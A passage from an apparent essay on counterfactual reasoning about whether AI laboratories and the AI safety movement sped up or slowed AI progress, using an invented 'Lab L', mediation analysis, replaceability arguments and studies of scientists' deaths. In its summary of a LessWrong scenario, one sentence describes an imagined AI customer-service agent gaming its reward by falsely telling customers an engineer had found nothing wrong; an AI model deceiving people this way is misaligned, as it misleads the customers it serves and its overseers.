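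The definition is circular, as Goodman himself recognised, because it uses one counterfactual to decide another. So it can't produce a comparison world, but it is a good check on an existing one. The standard example is Robert Fogel's claim that the American economy of the nineteenth century would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways. He based this partly on the argument that Americans would have had a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. As Tetlock and Belkin recount, the philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that predicts American cars fifty years early should also predict railways, though this did not show that Fogel's conclusion was wrong.

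A defender of Lab L can make the same mistake by arguing that demand for powerful AI was so strong that somebody was bound to open such a laboratory. The defender then needs to explain why Lab L itself did not open in the comparison world. If its investor refused over a personal quarrel, the demand is still there and another team could meet it. But if the investor refused because everyone with money had decided that AI was hopeless, nobody would fund a replacement either.

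As with Zeus's weight, the answer depends on how the change comes about. In Virmajoki's example, a kitchen without oatmeal still has bread if the children finished the oatmeal, but probably not if nobody went to the shop. Virmajoki doesn't find this very troubling, and says we should imagine removing the oatmeal in a way that has no separate effect on the bread, and not confuse "if there had been no oatmeal" with "in the most likely circumstances in which there is no oatmeal". The distinction is useful when we imagine a world without OpenAI. Perhaps the most likely reason for the company never to have existed is that people in 2015 were less excited about AI in general. But comparing our world with that one would measure the effect of the excitement, of which OpenAI was only a part.

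Lebow thinks such clean removals are "no more realistic than surgical air strikes". In his example, Richard Nixon wins the very close election of 1960. Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy, so it seems he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But a more hawkish president would probably also have sent American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. Castro would then have fallen, and there would have been no communist Cuba in which to put missiles.

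Virmajoki and Lebow can both be right if we remove only the organisation and then let everything that depends on its removal change. In the 2020 thread, for example, Vaniver asked readers to suppose that OpenAI exists because of DeepMind and will succeed in building beneficial AI, and that DeepMind alone would have failed. DeepMind's direct effect on the risk would then be bad, but its total effect would be good. Someone who removes DeepMind but keeps OpenAI sees only the direct effect.

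Direct effects can still be worth knowing. Virmajoki says that on the Western Front, each side countered the other's offensives and the lines stayed where they were. An offensive therefore had almost no total effect on the lines, though it might have had a large effect if the enemy had not responded. Both comparisons are legitimate if the speaker says whether the response is held fixed. Arguments about the speed of AI are nearly always about the total effect, so the comparison should include rivals' reactions. Without Lab L, its rivals might hire faster because they face less competition for staff, or they might relax because nobody is chasing them.

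Later events can also bring history back to its old course. Lebow cites the historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker, who think that the Spanish Armada of 1588 came close to landing an army, and that this army would have conquered England. They add that Spain was already overextended and soon had a less capable king, so England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly quickly. In the invented figures for Lab L, the speed effect also shrinks over time. Measured against the vanishing baseline, it halves between the earlier milestone and the later one. Anyone making a claim about the speed effect therefore has to say which milestone they mean, and the claim is easier to support for the next model than for a system ten years away. Levy likewise prefers counterfactuals that make short-term predictions.

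This sort of recovery is also convenient to believe in. In a survey that Lebow reports, the specialists who most readily accepted general theories of international relations also dismissed plausible counterfactuals most firmly, and were the most likely to suggest later developments that would return history to its actual course. Someone convinced that computing power drives AI will probably find it just as easy to imagine a rival catching up. They may be right, but they need evidence about the rivals that doesn't come from the theory itself.

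### Where the connecting principles come from

Tetlock and Belkin would look for that evidence in established theory and statistics. Lebow replies that history and international relations have no generally accepted theories, and that political scientists have sometimes built their ideology into their data. He asks only that authors state which theories and findings they rely on. The evidence is somewhat better for AI, because researchers have measured how models improve with computing power and data. Those measurements can support a claim about what a rival would have achieved with a certain number of chips. They don't show whether anybody would have paid for the chips, and most of the disagreement about replacement is about that.

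The sixth criterion, projectability, is more helpful here. If money for AI always goes to another laboratory when one is unavailable, then in real cases where an investor turned one team down, a similar sum should have reached a competitor soon afterwards, and anybody can look for such cases. Virmajoki warns that historical tests are slow and that a failed prediction may not refute the principle, since a side assumption may be wrong (there may have been a financial crisis that year, for instance). *Predicting The Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2026) observes that historians routinely rely on expert judgement, but that few have considered making explicit predictions and testing them.

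Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought could keep its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki is content to map the possible histories that each theory allows. Such a map is a good reason to report several of Lab L's figures together, and it may be all that a historian needs. But someone deciding whether to fund the next Lab L must also assign probabilities to dispersal and replacement. Levy wants researchers to test each counterfactual explicitly against its competitors. For Lab L, that means asking how we should expect the records from 2018 to differ depending on whether another team was ready to take the money.

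### Options that nobody had

Some comparison worlds are consistent enough to imagine but contain a choice that nobody could have made. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options*, the writer and teacher Duncan Sabien argues that people who disagree or face a hard decision often consider at least one option that seems available only because they haven't thought it through. He compares this to imagining a world like ours except that gyroscopes do nothing strange. Such a world feels possible to him, but a physicist could list the ways in which it wouldn't work.

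One of his examples is a parent whose child wants to give up the piano. The parent imagines making the child carry on without harming their relationship. In many families, the real choice is between lessons with resentment and no lessons. Letting the child stop looks worse than it is when the parent compares it with the imaginary version.

Critics of an AI laboratory can mistakenly compare it with an alternative that was never possible. They might say that Lab L's founders should have hired the same staff and raised the same money, but used them only for safety research. If the staff came to build powerful models and the investors wanted to sell those models, the founders never had that option. They could have run a much smaller safety group, or none, and the critic should compare Lab L with those alternatives. Defenders can make the reverse mistake by comparing Lab L with a reckless competitor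 that nobody was about to start, which would make any real laboratory look good.

Whether an option was real depends on what people knew and controlled at the time. Some historians have argued that public health measures could have greatly reduced deaths from the Black Death. Lebow answers that fourteenth-century towns would have needed to know that human action could affect the spread of plague, and to have the power to stop trade over the objections of rich merchants, neither of which was realistic. The historian Niall Ferguson proposed a stricter test, which considers only alternatives that people at the time thought about and wrote down. Lebow rejects it because it excludes accidents, impulses and oversights, along with everyone who left no records. It also seems too lenient for judging a founder, since it would excuse anybody who failed to consider an obvious alternative. A written plan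 is good evidence that an option existed, but the lack of one doesn't rule the option out.

Sabien asks people to treat the label as a hypothesis, and he stresses that a third option often does exist. It is fair to compare what Anthropic did with a world in which it waited, since it did hold back its first Claude, but not with one in which it made everyone wait, because no single company had that power.

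Nobody could have chosen the vanishing baseline, but it can still be useful. Lebow defends what he calls miracle counterfactuals, such as John Mueller's account of a Cold War without nuclear weapons, a world that would require rewriting a century of science. Mueller used it to ask whether the weapons had really kept the peace. Month 132 can likewise be used to answer a question about the field, but not to judge what Lab L's founders should have done.

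The founders couldn't have chosen the world of month 117 either, because people can't decide to stop believing that AI is dangerous. An investor could have brought about something close to it by funding an equally able team that didn't share the founders' worry.

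## No entry, or entry with different views

Lab L's founders worried about AI, and the resulting caution delayed their laboratory by three months. But the worry may also be why they opened it. If they had never thought AI dangerous, they might have taken other jobs, and the milestone would have come three months later than it did. So their worry slowed AI down if they would have opened Lab L without it, and sped AI up otherwise.

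The same difficulty affects claims about real founders. Some people work on AI because they think it is dangerous, and that belief also affects what they do in the field. Anyone who imagines them without the belief has to decide whether they would still have entered the field.

### Three questions about the same founders

Let Y(v, e) be the month in which the milestone arrives. Here v = 1 if the founders hold their actual views about risk and v = 0 if they don't, while e = 1 if they open Lab L and e = 0 if they stay out. There are four combinations:

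- Y(1, 1) = 120, which is what happened
- Y(0, 1) = 117, entry with different views
- Y(0, 0) = 123, no entry, with different views
- Y(1, 0) = 123, no entry, with their actual views

The last figure assumes that founders who stay out do much the same work elsewhere whether or not they are worried. If worried founders had instead campaigned successfully for strict regulation, the figure could be 126. Anyone using a no-entry baseline therefore has to say what the founders do instead.

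With these four figures, we can separate three questions that people often run together.

| Question | What changes | Baseline | Speed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was entering right, given the views? | Entry only | No entry | +3 months |
| Did the views improve conduct, given entry? | Views only | Different views | −3 months |
| What did spreading the views do overall? | Views, and entry if it depends on them | A mixture of no entry and different views | Between +3 and −3 months |

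In 2018, the founders faced the question about entering. They feared the milestone, so they should count the three months as a harm, and they needed to expect the effect on conduct to outweigh it. The question about conduct matters to people who want to know whether a cautious laboratory behaves differently from a careless one. The question about spreading the views matters to people who write or fund books about the dangers of AI.

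Founders often defend their decision to enter by arguing that a laboratory run by people who didn't worry about risk would be worse. If true, this shows only that their views improved the laboratory, not that they were right to enter. A critic who finds that Lab L brought the milestone forward by three months might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the founders should never have heard the arguments about risk. But if they would have opened the laboratory anyway without hearing them, the milestone would have come in month 117, which is worse by the critic's own standard.

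### Direct and indirect effects

Researchers in causal inference call this kind of problem mediation. A treatment affects an outcome partly through something in between, called the mediator. Here the founders' views are the treatment, their entry is the mediator, and the milestone's arrival is the outcome.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) explains the distinctions with the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The total effect of the drug is what happens if doctors prescribe it and patients take aspirin as they please. The controlled direct effect is the difference the drug makes when everyone takes the same fixed dose of aspirin. The natural direct effect is the difference it makes when each patient takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the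 drug.

The natural and controlled direct effects can differ a great deal. Pearl describes a drug that works only with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The natural direct effect is zero because it holds aspirin at the amount the patient would take without the drug, which is none. But if aspirin is fixed at a normal dose, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect isn't zero.

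Founders who would open a laboratory only because they are worried are like this patient, because their caution can slow a laboratory down only if they have one. If they stay out, the milestone arrives in month 123 whether or not they are worried, so the natural direct effect of their worry is zero. The controlled direct effect, with entry fixed at "yes", is −3 months, which is the figure the different-views baseline gives.

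The natural indirect effect is measured by leaving out the treatment but setting the mediator to what it would have been with the treatment. In Pearl's example, the patient gets no drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. For Lab L, the founders don't worry but open the laboratory anyway. Compared with no entry, this brings the milestone forward from month 123 to month 117, so the indirect effect is +6.

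We might expect the direct and indirect effects to add up to the total. They give 0 + 6 = 6 months, but the worry brought the milestone forward by only three (from 123 to 120). Pearl proves a rule that works in general:

total effect = indirect effect − direct effect of the reverse change

The reverse change takes the worry away from founders who have already entered, which moves the milestone three months earlier, from month 120 to month 117. The total is therefore 6 − 3 = 3 months. Simple addition works in linear models, where undoing a change always has an equal and opposite effect to making it. It fails here because gaining the worry has no direct effect when the founders stay out, but losing it has an effect when they are running a laboratory.

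There is another way to split the three months. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) measures the indirect effect with the treatment in place. Here, that compares worried founders who enter with worried founders who stay out. The indirect effect is then +3 months, which added to a direct effect of 0 gives the total of 3. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains the difference between the two splits with a separate term for the interaction between the two paths. For Lab L this term is −3, because entry alone speeds AI up by six months and the founders' caution reduces that by three. So "how much did their entry speed things up?" has two correct answers, six months for founders without the worry and three for founders with it.

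Pearl points out that natural effects are useful for practical questions about blocking one path while leaving another open. In his example, a firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor needs to know what the decision would do if the competitor didn't react. Someone who warns about AI might similarly want to make existing developers more careful without inspiring anyone else to become a developer. A commenter in a LessWrong thread about *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* had tried something like this by talking to people privately instead of posting about AI. The commenter admitted that this might not have accomplished much, "but at least I didn't help OpenAI happen".

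### The chance that they would have entered anyway

So far, Lab L's founders either would or would not have entered without their worry. Usually nobody knows. Let p be the chance that they would have. Then:

expected month without the views = (1 − p) × 123 + p × 117 = 123 − 6p

speed effect of the views = (123 − 6p) − 120 = 3 − 6p

If p is 0.2, the expected month is 121.8, so the views sped AI up by 1.8 months. If p is 0.8, the expected month is 118.2, and they slowed it down by 1.8 months. The views sped AI up if p is below one half and slowed it down if p is above. (Pearl's rule gives the same result. With chance 1 − p, the worry is what brings the founders in, which is worth six months, and their caution then costs three: 6(1 − p) − 3 = 3 − 6p.)

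When p is exactly one half, the expected effect is zero. The views still made a difference of three months, but we don't know in which direction.

The threshold is one half only because Lab L's two differences happen to be equal. Entry with the views brings the milestone forward by three months compared with no entry, and the views delay it by three months compared with entry without them. In general:

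threshold for p = months gained by entering ÷ (months gained by entering + months lost to caution)

Suppose that Lab L's caution delayed the milestone by only one month, so that founders without the worry would have reached it in month 119. The threshold is then 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or three quarters. A laboratory that talks about risk but works almost as fast as any other can therefore count as having slowed AI only if its founders were very likely to enter anyway. A ready replacement lowers the threshold. If another organisation would have reached the milestone in month 121, the founders' entry brought it forward by only one month. With a three-month delay from caution, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or one quarter.

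The value of p also depends on how many people the lab needed and whether they decided independently. Lab L had two founders, neither of whom would have opened it alone. If each had a 60 per cent chance of entering without the worry, and they decided independently, the chance of both entering is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the views sped AI up by 0.84 months. If they would always have made the same choice, p stays at 0.6, and the views slowed AI down by 0.6 months. The real chance probably lies between 0.36 and 0.6, since friends who found a company together influence each other. An investor who put in money because of the danger lowers p further, unless somebody else would have paid.

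No one can get direct evidence about p, because Lab L's founders did worry and nobody saw what they would have done if they hadn't. *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (2015) notes that estimates of natural effects therefore depend on assumptions about cross-world quantities, which combine facts from two worlds that can't both exist.

We can still look for indirect evidence in what the founders were doing before they began to worry, and in whether people with similar training and opportunities but no such worry opened similar laboratories. The founders' stated motives also help, especially if they wrote them down at the time. Worry was only one of the motives at OpenAI and DeepMind, which suggests that p was well above zero for both companies, but not that it was above one half. OpenAI's anniversary essay is weak evidence on this point because Altman wrote it ten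 years later, when the company had strong reasons to sound optimistic.

### Which belief goes

"Views about AI risk" usually covers both the belief that AI could become enormously powerful, perhaps soon, and the belief that this would be dangerous. The first gives almost anyone ambitious a reason to enter the field. The second is a reason to be careful, although it also leads some people to enter the field.

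If the founders lose only the belief in danger, they still expect AI to transform the world and may well want to build it, so p is perhaps 0.8. If they lose both beliefs, they see AI as one branch of software among many, and p may be 0.2. With Lab L's figures, the founders' views slowed AI down by 1.8 months in the first case and sped it up by 1.8 months in the second.

However, this calculation gives too early a date for the second case. Founders who expect little from AI have no reason to spend a fortune on it, so their laboratory wouldn't reach the milestone in month 117. It might be slower than the actual Lab L, or give up on the milestone. Month 117 makes sense only for founders who still believe in AI's power, which is why the different-views baseline removes only their beliefs about risk.

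### Whether "same people, other views" is a possible world

Pearl quotes an American court ruling that gives a well-known test for discrimination at work. The test is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". For hiring, he interprets this as an instruction to employers to treat men's applications as though they were women's. This change is easy to imagine because the employer sees an application, and someone could change one line of it.

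The founders' views affected which colleagues they chose, which investors they approached, what they promised them, and who wanted to join. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of chief executives mentioned that Dario Amodei's connections with effective altruists let him hire many of them. If we remove the founders' views early and let the consequences follow, the organisation may have different staff and funding. If we keep the staff and funding anyway, we are imagining people who join a laboratory for reasons they no longer have. In the terms of the previous section, their presence may not be cotenable with the founders' lack of worry.

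One way to avoid this is to move the divergence point to just after the founders enter. They open Lab L because they are worried about AI, and a month later an argument persuades them that it is safe. This is plausible, since people do change their minds, and everything before then stays the same. The comparison shows how the founders' continuing worry affected the way they ran the laboratory. It excludes any effect the worry had already had on hiring and agreements with investors, so it probably understates the effect of their views on their conduct.

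The founders could also have believed in AI's power without ever acquiring the worry. Such people existed. The writer Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, predicted when computers would overtake human beings, and Kurzweil looked forward to it. This world is also possible, but its laboratory resembles Lab L less. It might have opened in another year with only one of the two founders.

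The hardest case is founders who would not have entered at all without the worry. To compare their conduct with and without it, we have to suppose that something else brought them in. Founders drawn by a very large salary may release models as fast as they can, while founders who are merely curious may take their time, so month 117 could just as well be month 114 or month 121. This is the problem of different versions of a treatment again, and it makes −3 months a poor summary of what the worry did unless the speaker says what replaced it.

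"Same people, other views" describes possible worlds, provided that we say when the views changed and what the founders believed instead. Choosing a later date for the change keeps the laboratory closer to the real one but shows less of the views' influence. The question about spreading the views avoids this problem because we can remove the views and accept whatever follows, including different staff or no laboratory.

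### Blaming the people who gave the warning

Some critics blame the AI safety movement for speeding up AI. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accuses people who warn of human extinction of doing their best to accelerate AI, and describes some of them as among the industry's biggest champions. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) says he thinks the movement inspired people to create OpenAI and other leading laboratories by spreading the belief that superintelligent AI was achievable and supremely powerful.

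This argument is mostly about belief in AI's power. The movement taught that powerful AI was possible and would be dangerous. On Landau-Taylor's account, software entrepreneurs acted only on the claim that it was possible.

He has evidence for some of the steps. DeepMind's first investor was Peter Thiel, a donor to MIRI, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Thiel met DeepMind's founder at a MIRI event. Another early investor, Jaan Tallinn, was a leading donor to the movement. These facts are good evidence that the movement contributed to what happened, but they don't show that DeepMind would have failed without it. Thiel might have heard of the company some other way, and Google's purchase suggests that within four years DeepMind could attract a buyer with ordinary commercial reasons. Tallinn's investment would have been harder to replace if he made it because he was worried about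 AI.

The movement sped AI up only if its teaching brought in people or money that would otherwise have stayed away, nobody else would have quickly done the same work, and the extra speed exceeded the delay its caution caused at the laboratories. Landau-Taylor's evidence is mainly about what brought people and money in. His conclusion could still be right, but for Lab L the same history of influence is compatible with anything from +3 to −3 months.

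### A world where nobody worried

The most detailed attempt to imagine a world without the movement is *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, which Davidmanheim posted on LessWrong on 5 October 2025. He accepts that the safety-minded companies accelerated AI, but objects that people who blame Yudkowsky or the effective altruists for this seem to assume that safety would have been a focus anyway.

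In his comparison world, Yudkowsky never talks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to Demis Hassabis or to Sam Altman. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become worried. Nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Both beliefs are gone, and p, the chance that the founders would have entered without them, is zero for all three companies.

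AI then starts slowly. Neural networks still succeed at recognising images in 2012, but the big investments in chips and data centres come years later than in our world. Researchers at Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories do most of the work. In 2021 cloud providers begin to sell language models somewhat better than GPT-2, and customers treat them as dull but profitable software. In 2023 the models are hardly any bigger. Hobbyists discover that much larger ones work far better but can't afford to continue, and the big firms take over.

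Davidmanheim describes progress in the imagined world as "a slower ramp but a far more explosive ending". In 2025 its largest models match the computing power of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT in 2022. In 2026 they are as big as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the imagined world is about three years behind ours. But chips have improved in the meantime, and a model of that size costs millions of dollars, compared with a hundred million or more for GPT-4. Companies can afford much more, so they then spend billions, and by early 2027 they have models at the level of an imagined GPT-6. By 2028 the world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI overtakes human experts in 2027.

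Safety gets much less attention throughout. Companies see little reason to pay for training on people's judgements of the models' answers. In 2025 a telecoms company rewards its AI agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. The company apologises after a scandal, and the industry responds with better monitoring screens. By 2026 a few laboratories are funding research into why systems pursue the wrong objectives, because the failures cost them money. People begin to treat safety as urgent only in 2028, when it is probably too late.

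Davidmanheim writes that "none of this is evidence" and calls it merely a story. He thinks the usual alternative, in which AI develops slowly without the movement and there is more time to make it safe, is just as fictitious. Still, the story shows that one can consistently think the movement brought forward the language models of the early 2020s by years and a later milestone by much less, and that people would have had less time to prepare without it. The reason, as in OpenAI's argument for an early start, is that cheaper chips let latecomers scale up faster.

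How likely this is depends on the supply of chips. In the story, the Dutch company ASML, which has a monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to Intel, Nvidia, TSMC and others during the pandemic because of production problems and pressure from European regulators. This lets chipmakers expand quickly when demand arrives. It is hard to see why the absence of worry about AI would lead to such a deal, and one commenter remarked that the timeline might need more than one divergence point. If ASML kept its monopoly, the companies of 2027 would have the money for enormous models but might wait years for enough chips, and the imagined world would stay further behind.

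### Six months or several years

Another commenter under the essay thought that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would look much more like ours. The commenter thought that different people and companies would lead, less work would be done on alignment, and progress would be perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025.

The commenter reasoned that the idea of thinking machines was already everywhere. Introductory philosophy courses taught it, science fiction was full of it, and the chess computer Deep Blue had been a major cultural event. People knew that computers were rapidly getting faster. Once neural networks began to improve, somebody would have wanted to make them play Go or hold a conversation. Yudkowsky also introduced founders to funders, but the commenter thought that many people were looking for similar opportunities, so other combinations of founders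 and funders would have formed without him, a little later or working a little less well.

Davidmanheim replied that people who argue like this assume "nothing could really be different, technology is predetermined". He asked whether Microsoft and Facebook, with the goals they had, would have concentrated on language models. He pointed to nuclear power and to solar power, which he said was abandoned for a couple of decades when there was no excitement or market pressure behind it. He also thought the commenter was ignoring founder effects, the lasting influence of the people who start a company or a field. He saw a tremendous difference between firms whose founders cared about safety from the start and those whose founders did not.

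The commenter has the stronger argument about speed. In Davidmanheim's story, language models make money from 2021, so the market pressure that solar power lacked is there from the beginning. Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 also suggests a difference of months more than years. But the commenter's appeal to a general wish for thinking machines doesn't explain why a company would spend a very large sum on a bigger language model before anyone had shown that it would work. Both were also guessing, and about different worlds, since the commenter removed two thinkers and their direct replacements, while Davidmanheim removed everybody's worry.

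Founder effects are a stronger argument about conduct. Engineers can fix a model's mistakes without any theory of AI risk. Davidmanheim expects that in the quiet world they would fix them one at a time, with more tests and better monitoring, and would never ask whether a more capable system might have goals of its own. He notes that intelligent people still reason this way after years of hearing the opposite argument. The commenter, who also expected less work on alignment, doesn't really disagree. However, comparing today's companies can't show how large the effect is. The firms with worried founders were mostly new companies that set out to build AGI, while many of the others were large companies that sold advertisements or office software. The two groups would have behaved differently even if everyone had been equally worried.

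Accidents could have produced some of the same concern without the movement. One commenter imagined that the makers of Replika, an AI companion app, might have rediscovered large language models. When some users came to harm, politicians would have begun to ask how to give a chatbot human values. The commenter later called this unlikely, because nobody had made much effort to deal with the badly behaved chatbots that Meta actually released.

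### Without one person, or without the idea

Yudkowsky's ideas could easily have arisen without him. In a separate LessWrong discussion, one participant guessed that if he had never been around, the situation in AI safety would be "somewhat but not incredibly different", though probably substantially worse. Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman were already discussing these risks. Paul Christiano, later a leading alignment researcher, would probably have come across them, and so would the early effective altruists, though more slowly. Another participant doubted that the effective altruists would have. LessWrong, the forum that grew around Yudkowsky's writing, was one of three communities from which effective altruism developed, so without it the movement might never have taken up AI.

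We would want to know how many people could have thought of the idea independently. This is difficult to count because, as a commenter on the quiet timeline pointed out, anyone able to discover the risks alone had probably already met Yudkowsky's version of them. Without it, they might have worked the idea out a few years later, or not at all. Bostrom is the usual example of someone who had such worries independently, which is why removing Yudkowsky alone probably changes fairly little. If several people were close to the idea, Yudkowsky mainly made it appear sooner and in his own words, though the idea itself could still have had a large effect.

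The same distinction matters for what the movement does next. Landau-Taylor predicts that it will repeat its mistake with governments. If activists convince the United States that AI is the key to the future and too dangerous for private companies, he expects the government to develop it for military purposes, as it has done with other powerful technologies. Marcus similarly complains in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that doomsday predictions led the government to believe AI is powerful and try to seize it. His complaint is about who controls AI, so it could be right even if the warnings didn't change the date of any milestone.

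In the thread about Landau-Taylor's essay, a commenter replied that an alarmed government would help safety more than it would help speed. By the commenter's figures, the world spends about $200 billion on making AI more capable and only $0.1 billion on making it safe. An extra $10 billion would raise spending on capability by 5 per cent, but would raise spending on safety about a hundredfold. The commenter gave no source for these figures, and a government that wanted weapons might give nothing to safety. But the figures show why the effect of a warning depends on what its audience was already doing. A warning can bring a founder into a field they would otherwise have ignored. A government that would have paid for military AI anyway is like a founder with a high p. The warning can't bring it in, so what matters is whether the warning makes it more careful.

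## Who would have filled the gap

When a laboratory doesn't open, other people may do some of its work. The replacement share is the fraction of an organisation's contribution that others would have supplied in its absence. A gross effect assumes that nobody fills the gap, and the share turns it into a net effect:

net effect = gross effect × (1 − replacement share)

In the invented example of Lab L, the gross effect is 12 months, measured against the vanishing baseline. If others would have supplied three quarters of the laboratory's contribution, the net effect is 12 × (1 − 0.75) = 3 months, the same as under the dispersal baseline. Anyone who says "somebody else would have built it" is assuming that the share others would have supplied is one, and a critic who credits a company with everything it did is assuming that it is zero.

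Small errors in the share matter most when the share is high. Lab L's net effect is 1.2 months if the share is 0.9 and 2.4 months if it is 0.8. A defender who claims that others would have filled nearly the whole gap therefore has to specify how much of it they would have filled.

A laboratory supplies staff, money, computing power and ideas, and some of these are much easier to replace than others. Lab L's 12 months might divide like this:

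| What Lab L supplied | Gross effect | Replacement share | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 months | 0.8 | 0.8 months |
| Money | 3 months | 0.9 | 0.3 months |
| Computing power | 2 months | 0.8 | 0.4 months |
| Ideas | 3 months | 0.5 | 1.5 months |
| Together | 12 months | 0.75 | 3 months |

Ideas account for a quarter of the gross effect but half of the net effect, because they are the hardest to replace.

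Adding up the rows assumes that each input works independently of the others, which is only roughly true. Money pays for staff and chips, so its row should include only its other effects, such as keeping the laboratory open through a bad year. The inputs are also needed together. Suppose the milestone requires all four, and that without Lab L its rivals would have had the money and the chips by month 121, the staff by month 122 and the ideas by month 123. The milestone again arrives in month 123, but now the missing ideas cause the entire delay, and giving the rivals more money would not have shortened it. Finding out which input would have arrived last is therefore a useful step before estimating all four shares.

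### Staff

The best-known version of the argument comes from career advice. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate who could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned the job down, somebody slightly less efficient would take it and perhaps save nine, which means that her taking the job saves one extra life a week. If she took a well-paid job instead and gave away most of her salary, her donations would be much harder to replace, because the next person in that job would probably give very little.

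MacAskill applied the same reasoning to jobs that do harm. In his example, Sophie, an engineer at a petrochemical company, makes others worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than it would with her replacement. An engineer who thinks AI is dangerous can use this argument to justify joining a leading laboratory, since somebody else would otherwise do the work.

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, used to illustrate the replaceability argument with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. It corrected itself in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The argument shows that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. A very harmful job would still do a lot of harm if its true impact were half what it seemed. An employer may not find anyone else at the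 same salary. Even if it finds someone, the top candidate may be far better than the next one. Whoever would have got the job is also free to work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes presenting a misleadingly simple view, which it had used to partly defend potentially harmful jobs.

Sophie's impact depends heavily on the share of the benefit that would have happened anyway. MacAskill first sets this share at 0.9, so she saves one life a week. When he later compares charity work with philanthropy, he assumes a share of 0.5 for her charity job, and at that share she would save five. Both shares are illustrations and don't come from data about charities.

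80,000 Hours also objected on moral grounds that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. This may be a good reason to refuse a job at a laboratory, but it doesn't change how the job affects the speed of AI progress.

Comparing a worker only with their immediate replacement overlooks a chain of further replacements. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the Iteration Effect. If an engineer joins Lab L, the candidate who came second may go to a rival, the rival's second choice may go to a university, and so on. The effect on AI as a whole depends on the entire chain. If the last person in it wanted to work in AI but takes a job at a bank, AI has no more workers than before. But if every candidate finds a job in AI, the field has gained an engineer, even though Lab L could easily have filled the post with someone else.

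80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. That is sensible for a single job, but there is nobody to ask about an entire laboratory. Instead, we can look at where people went when they left, whether rivals had vacancies for them, and whether those rivals would have let them do the same work. A labour market that can easily replace one engineer may be unable to replace two hundred at once, so the share of work that others would have done can be much lower for a laboratory's whole staff than for any one of them.

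### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Sudden deaths give researchers a better way to study the loss of an important person, because the causes usually have nothing to do with the state of the person's field. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008; final version 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. It followed 5,267 pairs of a dead scientist and a surviving co-author, and compared the survivors with similar scientists whose own eminent co-authors were still alive. After the death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover.

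The fall was larger for co-authors who worked on similar topics. It was no larger for those whose late colleague was well connected at the main funding agency, so the loss of a patron doesn't seem to explain it. The researchers concluded that the co-authors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

This result seems to count against the view that everyone is replaceable, but it covers only people who had worked with the dead scientist. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares whole subfields. It covers 3,076 subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked before dying while still active, and 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had survived. After the deaths, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent less in the affected subfields, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. There were many more outsiders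 than collaborators, so publications overall rose by 5.2 per cent, although the margin of error runs from about −1 to +11 per cent.

This suggests that an AI laboratory's closest colleagues are a poor guide to who would fill the gap, since people may come in from elsewhere. The outsiders had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a luminary, not because the luminary had blocked their grants or papers. If a famous laboratory discourages newcomers in the same way, an estimate based only on its existing rivals will put the replacement share too low.

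However, the 5.2 per cent doesn't show whether the newcomers made up for the dead scientists' lost work, because the researchers left those scientists' own papers out of their counts. They also measured how much people published, not when particular discoveries arrived. The newcomers drew on a different scientific literature, and their additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. A field can thus recover by pursuing different work. For instance, if another team had taken OpenAI's place and worked on robots that learn by trial and error, AI research might have been just as active, but language models might have come years later.

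Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do everything, as in high-energy physics. AI in 2016, when OpenAI started with about fifteen people, was arguably more like the life sciences. Today, a newcomer would need an enormous number of chips to replace a leading laboratory, so the study gives much less reason to expect that one would.

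### Discoveries that several people make

The replacement share for ideas depends on how many other people would have had them. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway, and asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

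By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases of multiple discovery, according to a passage by Brian Potter that (Roughly) Daily reproduces. Merton thought that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that appear to have had only one discoverer. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished. Other scientists later made them independently.

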